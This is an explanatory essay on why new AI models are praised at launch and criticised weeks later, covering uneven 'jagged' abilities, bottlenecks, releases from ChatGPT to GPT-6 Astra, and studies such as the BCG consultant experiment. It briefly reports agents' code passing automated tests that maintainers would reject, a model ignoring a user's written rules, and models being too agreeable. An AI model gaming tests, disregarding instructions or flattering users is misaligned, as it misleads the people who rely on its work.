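# Why new AI models impress and then disappoint, and what this says about the pace of AI progress

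## What the pattern is and the terms needed to discuss it

AI companies release new general-purpose language models every few months, and the reception often follows the same pattern. Early users call the new model a breakthrough. Within weeks, people who have tried it on their own work report its errors, and enthusiasm fades. A common explanation is that the models' abilities are uneven, so a model can do nearly all of a job superbly and still fail at the job because it can't do one part. The pattern matters for forecasting because some observers take the disappointments as a sign that AI is improving slowly, while others think they distract from very fast improvement.

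Two events in November 2026, four days apart, illustrate the unevenness. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. He had found it with Anthropic's model Claude (Williams, 2026, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*). The proof is about 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of a mathematical argument. Lean users certified it within a day (Lean and Mathlib communities, 2026, *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*).

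On 24 November researchers at Google published *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), which tested 18 models on 544 easy questions. One question shows a picture of coffee mugs and asks how many of those in front have no steam rising from them. The answer is four, and models from several companies got it wrong. The five best models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. The researchers also sorted the questions into groups of four close variants and gave credit for a group only if the model was consistently right across variants and repeated runs. On that measure the same five averaged 85.8%. The top scorer, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, reached 92.4%, which means it failed about one group in thirteen (Rojas, 2026, *An AI reliability test scored one chatbot at over 92 percent*). These figures overstate how often models fail easy questions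 in general, because Kelly and colleagues built the test from questions that at least one model had already failed.

### How developers make and test the models

A frontier model is one of the most capable general AI models available at a given time. Examples in late 2026 include GPT-6.2 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2.

Developers train such a model in stages. The first and largest is pretraining, in which the model learns to predict the next word of a sentence. Training corrects each guess, and the guesses improve over enormous numbers of sentences. Learning to predict text can produce skills that do not look like prediction. *How a Simple Puzzle Reveals the Jagged Edge of AI’s Abilities* (Bhatia, 2026) gives a small example with the 15 puzzle, a grid of numbered tiles that a player slides into order. Bhatia wrote each solved puzzle as a sentence, using sixteen symbols for the starting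 board and then one symbol for each tile moved. When a model trained on these sentences guesses the next word, it is in effect choosing the next move.

After pretraining, developers train models with reinforcement learning on checkable tasks, which rewards answers that a computer can verify. The model attempts each problem many times, a program marks the attempts (for example, by running the code the model wrote), and training makes the successful kind of attempt more likely. In the October 2025 talk *Taking Jaggedness Seriously*, Toner attributes the rapid gains in mathematics and programming to this method. A computer can't mark business strategy this way, because nobody knows for years whether a strategy was good. Nor can it mark one of Toner's other examples, arranging a child's summer camps around friends, dates and reviews. The method therefore makes models uneven, because it improves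 them most at tasks a computer can mark.

Developers also use inference scaling, which means letting a model compute for longer on each question to get better answers. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) found that it had brought particularly large gains on complex problems in mathematics, software engineering and science. On the Google test, it helped far less with pictures than with text and symbols.

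Researchers compare models using benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test tasks. Benchmark builders tend to prefer questions with definite answers because these are easy to mark. A high score is therefore good evidence of a model's ability to do that sort of work and weaker evidence of its other abilities.

Much of the recent interest is in agents, which are models that take many steps by themselves, using tools such as a browser or a code editor, to finish a task. One common measure of agents is the time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time, where length is how long the task takes a skilled person. A model with a time horizon of eight hours therefore fails at half of the eight-hour tasks in the test.

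The tasks behind such measurements are mostly tidy. Messy tasks have unclear goals, slow feedback, many parties, and success that is hard to check. Toner describes a colleague who manages research grants at Georgetown University. The work doesn't require brilliance, but it involves several awkward computer systems and partly outdated guidance documents. It also requires knowing whom to ask for an exception and whether to email or phone them. Little of this exists as text that anyone could paste into a model.

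### The jagged frontier

Jaggedness means that a model does some hard tasks very well but fails at others that seem easier to people. *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability* (Morris, Altman and colleagues, 2026) defines it similarly, as expert-level performance on many challenging tasks alongside failure at some that most people find simple. Both definitions are based on how difficult tasks are for people. By that standard a pocket calculator is jagged too, but this surprises nobody because everyone knows what a calculator can and cannot do. Users don't know this about language models, and they can't tell from a good legal summary that the same model will miscount the mugs.

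The word comes from an experiment with management consultants that Fabrizio Dell'Acqua, Ethan Mollick and seven co-authors published in September 2023. They wrote of a "jagged technological frontier", with some tasks inside it and others, apparently no harder, outside. (Frontier here means the boundary of what AI can do, whereas in "frontier model" it means the leading edge of the industry.)

In July 2024 the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy posted a note on "jagged intelligence", a phrase he believed to be new. His example was a leading model that could solve complex mathematical problems but went wrong when asked whether 9.11 or 9.9 is larger. Mollick replied with a link to the 2023 paper, and Karpathy conceded that he might have come across it. O'Toole (2026) recounts the exchange in *Phrase*, a note to the American Dialect Society's mailing list, and concludes that the paper probably inspired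 the phrase. By April 2026 the term had reached general newspapers. Metz (2026), in *How ‘jagged intelligence’ can reframe the AI debate*, suggests that it is a better guide to AI's effect on jobs than comparisons with human intelligence as a whole.

The weak spots of AI models change over time. Mathematics was a well-known one when Dell'Acqua and Mollick's paper came out, but three years later it is where models have their most striking successes. Toner's example from 2024 was models that scored around 50% on doctoral-level science questions but struggled to tell whether two lines in a drawing crossed once or twice. Models still have difficulty with drawings, and visual perception accounted for 73% of all wrong answers in the Google test of November 2026. The leading models now get most of even those questions right on a single try, but not consistently.

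### Bottlenecks and reverse salients

Unevenness matters because a job often needs both a model's strong abilities and its weak ones. A bottleneck is the step or ability that limits a whole process, however good the rest is. In the December essay *The Shape of AI*, Mollick (2025) bases an account of AI progress on this idea.

Some of the bottlenecks Mollick describes are weaknesses in the models. Models at the time did not read medical images well enough to replace doctors, and they were too agreeable to make good therapists. He emphasized memory most. A model does not permanently learn from the tasks it does, the way a new employee does. Researchers call this missing ability continual learning. Other bottlenecks are outside the models. Even if AI produced ten times as many promising drugs, drug companies would still have to recruit patients for clinical trials and wait for results, and regulators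 would still have to read the applications.

In the essay's most instructive case, researchers used GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from 2025, to redo a whole issue of Cochrane reviews, the careful surveys of medical evidence that doctors rely on. The system screened more than 146,000 citations, extracted the data and ran the statistics. It finished twelve reviews in two days, work that would have taken people about twelve years, and made fewer errors than human reviewers. However, it could not open supplementary files or write to a study's authors for unpublished data. Those gaps caused less than 1% of the errors, but Mollick thinks they were enough to keep a human expert in the process. A less gloomy reading is that a job cut from twelve years to two days plus some correspondence has changed enormously, even if it isn't fully automated.

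Mollick then borrows a term from Thomas Hughes, a historian who studied how electrical power systems grew. A salient is a military term for a bulge in an advancing front line, and Hughes called a part of a technical system that lags behind the rest a reverse salient. For example, Edison's early direct-current stations could not supply customers economically beyond a short distance. Inventors and engineers concentrated on the problem and developed the alternating-current system, which carried power much further. A bottleneck may go unattended for decades before developers concentrate on it and it becomes a reverse salient.

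Mollick argues that AI companies concentrate on fixing bottlenecks, so progress comes in sudden jumps. A single weakness keeps AI from doing a whole class of work, and outsiders conclude that it never will. When a company fixes the weakness, all of that work becomes possible at once. His main example is image generation, which improved in late 2025 and suddenly made AI-produced slide presentations usable. He advises watching bottlenecks instead of benchmarks. He makes this argument as an essayist, from a few well-chosen cases, and gives no way to predict which bottlenecks will be overcome.

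Mollick's essay also includes an opposing view from the writer Tomas Pueyo, who holds that jaggedness will stop mattering because human ability stays roughly fixed while AI's grows. In his view, once a model's worst skill passes the best human's, it makes no difference how far that skill trails the model's others. Mollick answers that some weaknesses, especially memory, may not improve with the rest.

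### Three claims and two readings

People discussing disappointing releases tend to conflate three claims: that opinions of a model swing after its release, that a model's weakest abilities limit its use, and that the swings are evidence about the pace of progress. Any of these claims can be true while the others are false.

The claim that opinion swings is about people. Bauschard (2026) recounts in *Did AGI Arrive Yesterday?* that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, announced "Welcome to the AGI era" at the launch of GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that matches people at most intellectual tasks.) Twelve days later, Kruer (2026) wrote in *why i'm still bearish on LLMs after navier-stokes* that current models need laborious oversight on even the simplest tasks. But an executive and a sceptical blogger would probably have disagreed in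 any month, so establishing a swing requires following the same people, or the same public, from launch day onwards. Opinion could also swing if models performed perfectly evenly across tasks but marketing raised hopes beyond what any product could meet.

The claim that a model's weakest abilities limit its use is a claim about work, and a test by the research group Epoch AI supports it. In November 2026, Epoch tried six models, including the two that lead its index of general ability, on tasks from its own staff's work. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none met the standard Epoch sets for an employee. The claim does not hold everywhere, however. Coey (2026), in *On Jaggedness*, points out that a model's worst performance hardly matters where one success is enough and checking is easy. The Riemann hypothesis, for example, needed only one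 correct proof. By contrast, worst performance matters a great deal for a chatbot that talks to millions of people, some of them in distress, because one bad conversation can do terrible harm.

The remaining claim, about the pace of progress, has the largest consequences because it bears on transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the economy and society on the scale of the industrial revolution. A person's timeline is their forecast of when a stated level of AI will arrive, and people do revise their timelines after a striking or disappointing release. But it is hard to infer the pace of progress from disappointment, which reflects how far a model fell short of expectations rather than how much it improved on the previous model. Slow diffusion, or spread through firms and daily life, can also make a fast-improving technology seem to have little effect. Lasting unevenness in what models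 can do does not imply slow change either. Toner expects models to stay jagged and also thinks they could be very disruptive in the short run. Bengio and colleagues, writing in February 2026, found it plausible that progress up to 2030 might slow, continue at its recent rate or accelerate dramatically.

One interpretation of the disappointment is that progress is slow. On this view, launch-day demonstrations show a model at its best, and ordinary use then reveals how little has changed. Kruer argues that famous mathematical results mislead in the same way. A theorem is already an exact specification, which mathematicians have examined for decades, and Lean can check any attempted proof. In most other work, someone must first write down precisely what counts as success, which can take more work than doing the job. Kruer notes that a typical processor project has about three specification and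 validation engineers for every designer. Software firms also still hire weak programmers who would score far below the models on benchmarks, which Kruer takes as evidence that the models cannot yet work unsupervised. The Riemann proof came two months after Kruer wrote, but it also solved a problem that was already exactly specified and whose proof could be checked.

On the opposite reading, disappointment is noise around a steep trend. Expectations jump at every launch and then fall, while the models keep improving. Coey observes that people who judge AI by its worst performance see slow progress, because every model so far has made basic mistakes, whereas people who judge it by its best performance see continued improvement. Coey treats the worst case as a lagging indicator, because by the time a model's poorest skill matches a human's, its average will be far above human level. Claims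 about what AI cannot do may also become outdated quickly. On 12 August 2026, Howlett's *Scientific American* article *No, Anthropic’s AI didn’t just solve math’s hardest problem* explained that Claude had made significant progress on a related question but had not proved the Riemann hypothesis. This was correct when published but out of date a hundred days later.

The two readings lead to different expectations about any particular weakness. If disappointment reflects slow progress, the failures users complain about today should remain largely unchanged in models released a year or two from now. If it is noise, those failures should disappear at about the pace of the general trend, though users will have found others by then.

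## Model releases and the reactions to them, case by case

AI researchers were overpromising decades before language models existed. In 1965 Herbert Simon, one of the field's founders, predicted that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. Funders soon lost patience. A US government committee concluded in 1966 that machine translation was slower, less accurate and more expensive than human translators, and a 1973 report by the mathematician James Lighthill led Britain to cut most of its support for university AI research. In the 1980s companies spent heavily on expert systems, programs that applied rules taken from human specialists. Many buyers found them costly to maintain and useless outside the cases the rules covered, and in 1987 the market for the specialized computers that ran them collapsed. People in the field call these slumps AI winters. Money and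 researchers left for years during each one, which has not happened after any disappointment since 2022.

### The "wall" of 2022, ChatGPT and GPT-4

In March 2022 the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of the field's reliance on neural networks, published an essay in *Nautilus* called *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall*. He argued that bigger models had become more fluent without becoming reliable or truthful, and doubted that making them even bigger would help. On 30 November that year, OpenAI released ChatGPT, and tens of millions of people were using it by the new year or soon after.

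OpenAI had promised very little. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote on 10 December that ChatGPT was "good enough at some things to create a misleading impression of greatness", and advised against relying on it for anything important. Stack Overflow, a site where programmers answer each other's questions, had already banned answers written with ChatGPT five days after the launch, because too many looked right but were wrong.

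People often cite Marcus's essay as a failed prediction. He misjudged how much the public would want such a system, but he was largely right about reliability. The date of ChatGPT's success is a poor guide to when the technology improved. Obsolete's *No, AI Progress is Not Grinding to a Halt*, a newsletter article from August 2025, notes that ChatGPT was a conversational version of technology nearly a year old, since OpenAI had released an instruction-following model in January 2022. Much of what astonished people in December therefore already existed when Marcus wrote his essay.

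GPT-4 came out on 14 March 2023. Within ten days, Microsoft researchers with early access wrote that it could reasonably count as an early and incomplete version of AGI. Companies such as Duolingo, Stripe and Morgan Stanley built it into their products. Soon afterwards, according to Obsolete, the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio began warning publicly that advanced AI might threaten human survival.

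By early summer many regular users were complaining that GPT-4 had become worse. Peter Welinder, an OpenAI vice president, denied it on 13 July and suggested that people who use a model heavily start noticing faults they had missed. A few days later Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou reported that GPT-4's accuracy at recognizing prime numbers had dropped from 97.6% in March to 2.4% in June. But Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, pointed out that every number in the test was prime. The March version almost always answered that a number was prime and the June version almost always answered that it wasn't, so neither could tell primes from other numbers. OpenAI had changed the model's behaviour, which can disrupt the work of people who depend on it, but the test did not show a loss of ability. The complaints did GPT-4 little lasting damage, and it remained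 the leading model for about a year.

### Reasoning models and the enthusiasm of early 2025

In November 2024 several news organizations reported that larger models were bringing smaller gains than their makers had hoped. According to The Information, OpenAI's next big model, code-named Orion, improved on GPT-4 by less than GPT-4 had improved on GPT-3. Bloomberg described similar trouble at Google and Anthropic. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who had left that year, told Reuters that the age of scaling was over and that everyone was looking for the next thing. Altman replied on X that progress had not hit a wall.

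By then OpenAI had already previewed o1, in September. It was the first of the company's reasoning models, which are trained by reinforcement learning to work through a problem at length before answering. On 20 December OpenAI announced a stronger one, o3, which made large gains on difficult tests of mathematics, programming and abstract puzzles. Orion was released in February 2025 as GPT-4.5. It got a lukewarm reception, and OpenAI stopped offering it to developers in July. The November reports were therefore right about Orion, but they misled readers who took them as news about AI in general.

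Enthusiasm peaked in the following months. Wiblin (2026), in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2025?*, collects the boldest statements. Altman declared in January 2025, "We are now confident we know how to build AGI." Demis Hassabis, then running Google DeepMind, thought AGI was probably three to five years away. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, thought it quite likely that a "country of geniuses" in a data centre would exist within two or three years. When the finished o3 reached users in April, Parrott (2025) wrote in *Vibe Check* that no model since GPT-4 had excited Dan Shipper so much. Shipper runs Every, a company that reviews new models after trying them for a few days.

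The mood changed in the second half of the year. Wiblin, who admits he had been very excited too, attributes this mainly to reinforcement learning on checkable tasks not improving models at messier work as much as people in the industry had expected. The models became much better at mathematics and code but still couldn't reliably book a flight or organize an event. More than two-thirds of the improvement also turned out to come from inference scaling, which costs money on every question and which companies could not keep increasing at the same rate. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel remarked that models were becoming more impressive as fast as the optimists had predicted, but more useful only as fast as the sceptics had. Many forecasters pushed back their predicted dates for AGI.

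People who had been enthusiastic really did change their minds, and they could give technical reasons. But Wiblin is unsure that those reasons justified expecting slower progress. AI companies had run into diminishing returns before, first with pretraining and then with training models to be helpful assistants, and each time they had found something else to scale up.

### GPT-5

OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, and Altman compared using it to talking with a PhD-level expert on any subject. Opinion of the model turned negative within a day.

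Many of the angriest users were upset because OpenAI had moved everyone to GPT-5 and removed the older models without warning, not because of the new model's abilities. Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash* describes a Reddit post, with 10,000 upvotes, by someone whom GPT-4o had helped through anxiety and depression. Others had lost workflows that depended on a particular model. Within three days of the launch, Altman had promised to bring GPT-4o back and called its sudden removal a mistake. The mechanism that automatically chose how powerful a model to use for each question had also broken down on the first day, which Altman said had made GPT-5 seem far less intelligent than it was.

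Marcus called GPT-5 "overdue, overhyped, and underwhelming". *New Scientist* reported that the model's modest gains suggested AI progress was slowing down, and the *Financial Times* asked whether AI was hitting a wall. The computer scientist Cal Newport made the most careful case for a slowdown in *The New Yorker*. In a shorter account for his own readers, *What if AI Doesn’t Get Much Better Than This?*, he explains that the great improvements in GPT-3 and GPT-4 came from pretraining larger models on more text. When this began yielding smaller gains, companies turned to refining models they had already pretrained, which he compares to souping up a car instead of building a better one. He thinks this will bring higher scores on particular tests and somewhat better products, but no more large leaps.

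Obsolete objects that critics judged GPT-5 against rival models only a few months old, whereas people had judged GPT-4 against much older technology. OpenAI had also released much of the improvement in models between the two. If it had given the name GPT-5 to o3, the name would probably have seemed better deserved. Some of the tests that critics cited also had too little room left for another large gain. On HumanEval, a programming test, GPT-3 solved nothing, GPT-4 solved 67% and GPT-5 solved 93.4%, so even a perfect score would not have matched GPT-4's gain. On SWE-Bench Verified, a harder set of real software problems, a late-2023 version of GPT-4 solved 2.8% and GPT-5 solved 65%. Obsolete grants that GPT-5 may have been a relative slowdown, though not a halt.

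The reception had political effects, but they are easy to exaggerate. Two days after the launch David Sacks, President Trump's adviser on AI, wrote that the "Doomer narratives were wrong". Obsolete adds that the government then let the chip company Nvidia sell a previously blocked chip to China. GPT-5 is unlikely to have caused this, because Nvidia had announced in July, before the launch, that it expected to receive the licences. The *Financial Times* quoted Miles Brundage, formerly OpenAI's head of policy, on why people now cared more about applications than about AGI. He complained that the paper had cut what he said next, that the technology was "still proceeding very rapidly".

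GPT-5 never became a celebrated model, even though Altman said that business demand had doubled after its release. But the broader inference that AI progress had stalled held up less well. Newport had asked whether AI was about as good as it would get for a while, and within four months many programmers thought they had seen a large leap.

### Karpathy and Claude Opus 4.5

Andrej Karpathy, whose phrase "jagged intelligence" had helped popularize the idea of uneven ability, called agents "cognitively lacking" on Patel's podcast in October 2025 and expected the problems to take about a decade to solve. He said agents could not use a computer well enough and did not remember what someone had told them. He had just written a small ChatGPT-like system and found agents of little help, because his code differed from the usual examples online and they kept misunderstanding it.

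Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 on 24 November. On 26 December Karpathy wrote that he had "never felt this much behind as a programmer". A month later he wrote that the share of his code written by agents had risen from about 20% in November to about 80% in December. He credited OpenAI's coding agent as well as Anthropic's, so the change was not due to one release alone.

Karpathy had quickly changed his mind about programming, but he had not withdrawn everything he said in October. In his January notes he still complained that agents made wrong assumptions without checking them and wrote needlessly complicated code. Faster coding also does not show that a model can learn on the job. Wiblin said that same month that many people thought agents were finally becoming able to work by themselves. If so, he said, it was because Anthropic had trained its models specifically on such work. The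 wider benefit that people had once expected from training on mathematics had still not appeared.

### The releases of 2026

In spring 2026 Anthropic released Claude Mythos only to selected organizations because of its ability to find security flaws. Ordinary users could not try the model, so they could not be disappointed by it. The main public complaint came from a competitor and was about how Anthropic presented the model. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* quotes Altman describing the talk around Mythos as "fear-based marketing" that helped Anthropic argue for keeping control of AI to itself.

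Claude Fable was released that summer, and its reputation lasted. When OpenAI released a major new model in September, reviewers compared it with Fable, and some kept using Fable. Claude Fable 5.2 came out only in November, so it is too early to say whether opinion of it will turn.

The major new model was GPT-6 Astra. At its launch on 3 September, Greg Brockman announced the AGI era, called the model a "generational leap" and said he personally believed OpenAI had reached AGI, according to Axios in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). OpenAI advertised that Astra could do anything a person can do on a computer, but its own figures were more modest. It reported that Astra scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer tasks, up from 65.7% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and took about half the time.

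Latent Space's *GPT-6 Astra* (2026), a roundup of posts on X, counted 36 million views and 164,000 likes for the model's announcement within nine hours. Early testers were also enthusiastic. The reviewer for Lenny's Newsletter's *GPT-6 Astra is a banger* used it to complete coding projects on which both Sol and Fable had failed repeatedly. Latent Space's staff had it run and monitor AI experiments for two days, which cost about $100, and estimated that a junior engineer would charge $200 to $1,000 a day for similar work. After reading all this, Alberto, who writes the newsletter The Algorithmic Bridge, said Astra's one big problem was that it was "too good". He doubted that anything it did in the real world could live up to such expectations.

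Doubts also appeared on launch day, mostly from different people. The testing company Artificial Analysis gave Astra 61 on its index of general ability, the same as Sol and five points below Fable 5.1, according to the Latent Space roundup. Each task cost 75% more with Astra than with Sol. But Astra was much less prone to give a wrong answer when it lacked the right one. On a test of this, the rate of wrong answers in such cases fell from 92% to 51%.

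OpenAI's most striking result also caused confusion. *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra, its most powerful model yet* (Forlini, 2026) explains that Astra scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a test of reasoning in unfamiliar situations, when it used a special harness, the software that connects a model to the task. With the test's standard harness it scored 66%, which was still far above Sol's 7.8%, so the headline figure exaggerated an improvement that was already very large. The next day, *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra’s evaluation metrics* (Forlini, 2026) reported that OpenAI had changed several published scores since the launch. Some changes made Astra look better, and some made Anthropic's models look worse.

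Most paying customers couldn't try the model at first because OpenAI had started with a limited group of organizations. Altman apologized for the "messy" rollout (Free Press Journal, *Sam Altman Apologises For 'Messy' ChatGPT-6 Astra Rollout*), and the company gave subscribers extra usage as compensation.

The newsletter Creator Economy gives the clearest account of a user changing his mind. The writer had planned to use Astra for everything he did in ChatGPT, but after less than a week he found it "both incredible and frustrating". It built impressive games and gave him good strategic advice, but it often explained how to do a task instead of doing it, and it didn't follow some of his written rules for producing a podcast, even after he simplified them. He hadn't had this trouble with Sol or Fable, and he decided to keep Sol for most routine work. Every's reviewers reached a similar conclusion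 in *Astra is worth the fuss. We’re still keeping Fable*. Astra produced writing and designs they wanted to keep, but Fable 5.1 was still better at complicated apps. Both reviews complain that Astra is uneven, which is much milder than the charge that GPT-5 had barely improved.

Opinion of Google's models moved in the opposite direction. Fortune (2026) reported in August that Gemini 3.5 Pro had missed three release deadlines. That month, after several of Google's best-known AI researchers had left or stepped back, the research firm SemiAnalysis published *Gemini is Cooked but GCP is Cooking*. In it, Kan, Brookhart and colleagues (2026) said they thought Google's chance of leading the industry again had fallen to zero.

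Google unveiled Gemini 4 Argon on 30 September, initially to a small group of cybersecurity partners (Mills, 2026, *Google unveils long-awaited Gemini 4*). It had excellent benchmark scores, but Bloomberg reported the same day that some Google employees found it less impressive in use. *Google stands by Gemini 4 performance as some claim it 'struggles'* (Schoon, 2026) brought the story to a wider audience. *追求“跑分”但“实测”平平，谷歌“新旗舰”Gemini 4被内部员工质疑*, a fuller account in Chinese by 鲍, says the doubts were mainly about coding, especially designing the visible part of apps and websites. Two people familiar with the model suspected "benchmaxxing", or raising test scores at the expense of usefulness. Google called the reports of poor coding inaccurate, and other employees thought the model had caught up with the best in the industry.

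More Gemini 4 models followed, including Carbon, which came out at the end of October and took first place on Artificial Analysis's index of general ability. Dylan Patel, a co-author of the SemiAnalysis article, then publicly apologized to Google. On 20 November, SemiAnalysis posted a mock apology form addressed to Hassabis, with boxes ticked for reasons such as not having read the model's documentation. The story appears in 凤凰网's Chinese article *给Gemini道歉，请自觉排队* ("To Apologize to Gemini, Please Queue Up", 2026). It also quotes Arthur Douillard, a Google DeepMind researcher whose team had kept printouts of the August article on their desks as motivation. He said that some of the criticisms had been true at the time.

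But the praise for Gemini 4 is also a first reaction. Neon, the model that users on X were calling crazy, was two days old when SemiAnalysis apologized. It is also a different model from Argon, so we cannot judge from its success whether the employees who doubted Argon were wrong.

The table lists the releases that have a clear claim to compare with the complaints. The times are approximate because they depend on whose opinion one follows.

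| Release | Strongest claim | Main complaint | Time until opinion turned |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, November 2022 | OpenAI made none; Altman stressed its limits | Convincing but wrong answers | Five days to the Stack Overflow ban, but enthusiasm kept growing |
| GPT-4, March 2023 | An early, incomplete AGI (Microsoft researchers) | It seemed to have become worse | About three months, among regular users |
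| o1 and o3, September to December 2024 | "We are now confident we know how to build AGI" (Altman) | Gains mostly in mathematics and code | Six months or more |
| GPT-5, August 2025 | Like a PhD-level expert on any subject (Altman) | Small improvement; loss of older models | Less than a day |
| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | The best model for coding and agents (Anthropic) | Wrong assumptions and complicated code | Opinion rose over about a month |
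| Claude Mythos, spring 2026 | Too dangerous for general release (Anthropic) | "Fear-based marketing" (Altman) | No clear turn |
| GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | "Welcome to the AGI era" (Brockman) | Uneven gains; ignored instructions | Hours to a week |
| Gemini 4, from September 2026 | Leading benchmark scores (Google) | Weak coding in real use | Doubts on the first day; opinion rose about five weeks later |

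### Were the cases chosen to fit?

People remember GPT-5 because it was the most anticipated AI release up to then and it disappointed them. Modest models that meet modest expectations are less memorable, so any list of famous releases will overrepresent hype followed by disappointment. OpenAI alone released GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol between GPT-5 and Astra, and none of them is a well-known example of this pattern.

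Some releases do not fit the pattern. Spokes Wiki's *Claude Opus 4.8* summarizes a review by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who found the model the best available but only an incremental improvement. It gained less than ten percentage points on most standard tests. Nobody had proclaimed a new era, and there was no backlash. Shipper and Parrott (2026), in *Vibe Check*, were warmer about GPT-5.4, which they thought had put OpenAI back in the race to build the best coding model. Gemini 3 was widely praised on its release in November 2025, and the later disappointment was with Google's failure to produce a successor. Sol's reputation improved by comparison when Astra arrived, since at least one user went back to Sol for its reliability.

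Some models disappointed and never recovered. Meta released Galactica, a language model for scientists, in November 2022 and withdrew the public demonstration after three days because the model invented plausible nonsense. Meta's Llama 4 was poorly received in April 2025, and its reception worsened when people discovered that the company had entered a specially tuned version in a popular ranking. GPT-4.5 did not recover either. Google abandoned Gemini 3.5 Pro because it missed the company's internal targets, according to 鲍. Critics judged all these models correctly, and better models from the same company or its competitors soon made those judgements irrelevant to the state of AI.

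Only four of the cases above follow a named or identifiable person through a change of opinion. Wiblin and the Creator Economy writer became less enthusiastic, while Karpathy and Patel of SemiAnalysis became more so. Four people are far too few to estimate how often opinions move in each direction, and all four write or broadcast for an audience that enjoys a change of mind. Still, these cases don't support the idea that people usually become less enthusiastic.

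Companies now release models so often that an impressive one will follow almost any pessimistic article within a few months, whether progress is speeding up or slowing down. This weakens the optimists' favourite story, in which sceptics say AI has hit a wall and a breakthrough soon embarrasses them. ChatGPT came less than nine months after Marcus's essay, o3 about six weeks after the reports on Orion, and Opus 4.5 three and a half months after GPT-5. Sceptics can choose their evidence just as selectively, because every release also has faults that someone will find within a week. A fair test would start with a complete list of releases instead of the memorable ones.

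## Experiments and user records on why first impressions fade

Enthusiasm for a new model can fade for several unrelated reasons. The company may have promised too much or demonstrated only the tasks that went well. Some failures may show up only after weeks of use. Users may also raise their standards as they get used to what the model can do. This resembles the "AI effect", the old observation that people stop regarding a task as a sign of intelligence once a machine can do it. The model itself may also have become worse, because companies keep changing the software behind a model's name after its release.

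Only the last explanation involves a change in the model, so researchers can test it by asking the same questions on different dates. The others are harder to separate. None of the studies below followed users from launch day, but several measured part of the process.

### Demonstrations and promotion

A demonstration misleads when its task is easier for a model than the work it is meant to represent. For example, Sida Peng and colleagues (2023) asked programmers to write a very basic web server and measured a 56% speedup from GitHub Copilot, an AI programming assistant. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, point out that most software work is nothing like this task, and that the model had probably been trained on many similar programs.

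Automatic marking can also make a model look more useful than it is. METR, the research organization where Becker and Rush work, examined AI agents' code that had passed the tests in SWE-Bench Verified. METR's *Notes* reported in March 2026 that the software's maintainers would have rejected about half of it. METR limited this warning to agents that get no further guidance or feedback.

Evidence about promotion is weaker, because a company can't easily hide its launch campaign from half its users. In *2025 in Review*, Breunig blames industry leaders for overselling AI with comparisons such as a PhD in your pocket, then getting upset when critics bring up the errors. The backlash against GPT-5 followed a claim of this kind, but OpenAI withdrew its older models at the same time, so we can't tell from this case how much the claim contributed.

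### Convincing mistakes

The experiment that gave the jagged frontier its name helps explain why users may not notice a model's failures at first. Dell'Acqua, Mollick and their colleagues ran it in 2023 with 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group (BCG). Its results are now dated, because the consultants used GPT-4 as it stood at the end of April that year. The final version of the paper, *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*, appeared in a journal only in March 2026, as Harvard's Digital Data Design Institute (2026) notes.

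Each consultant first did a task without AI as a baseline. The researchers then randomly assigned the consultants to work without AI, with GPT-4, or with GPT-4 plus videos and documents on how to use it well.

About half of the consultants worked on 18 tasks of a kind that GPT-4 had handled well in pretests. They thought up a shoe for a neglected market, divided the market into segments, and wrote a press release and an inspirational memo to staff. Those with GPT-4 completed 12.2% more tasks and worked 25.1% faster. Graders who did not know who had used AI scored their answers about 5.8 out of 10 on average, compared with 4.4 for those without it. Consultants who had done poorly on the baseline task gained the most. Shoe-design experts later regraded the answers and found an even larger improvement.

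The other half got a business case that the researchers had designed to be too hard for GPT-4 without human guidance. The consultants had to recommend which of a company's brands had the most potential for growth. The right answer depended on details in notes from interviews with company insiders, although the spreadsheet seemed to contain everything they needed. Of the consultants without AI, 84.5% got it right, compared with 70.6% of those with GPT-4 alone and 60% of those who also got the training. The training may have encouraged people to rely on the model too much, although the difference between the two GPT-4 groups could be due to chance.

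Separate graders, who did not know the right answer, rated how coherent and persuasive each recommendation was. They scored recommendations written with GPT-4 higher than unaided ones, even among wrong answers, where the gap was about 1.4 to 1.8 points out of 10.

A consultant who hands in a well-argued recommendation for the wrong brand has no reason to be disappointed until a colleague checks the interview notes or the brand fails to grow. In the blog post *20th July 2023*, the programmer Willison (2023) favoured the same explanation for complaints about GPT-4 as OpenAI's Peter Welinder, which was that people were noticing flaws they had missed at first. The theoretical paper *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (Gans, 2026) similarly shows that users who can see only a model's average quality may be slow to learn where it is reliable.

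But the BCG researchers did not follow the consultants for long enough to see whether they changed their minds. They also used only one case of the harder kind, chosen for its difficulty. The result shows that able professionals can do worse with AI on familiar work, but not how often this happens.

Other trials differ on who does worse with AI. The BCG paper compares its results with a law-school experiment by Choi and Schwarcz, in which weak students gained enormously from AI and strong ones did worse. Among small-business owners in Kenya, Otis and colleagues found that strong performers benefited from AI's advice, while weak ones tended to do worse when they followed it. The findings are more consistent on which tasks benefit. Earlier research had generally found that AI helps people more with producing ideas and text than with making decisions, and the BCG results fit this pattern.

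### Developers who thought they were faster

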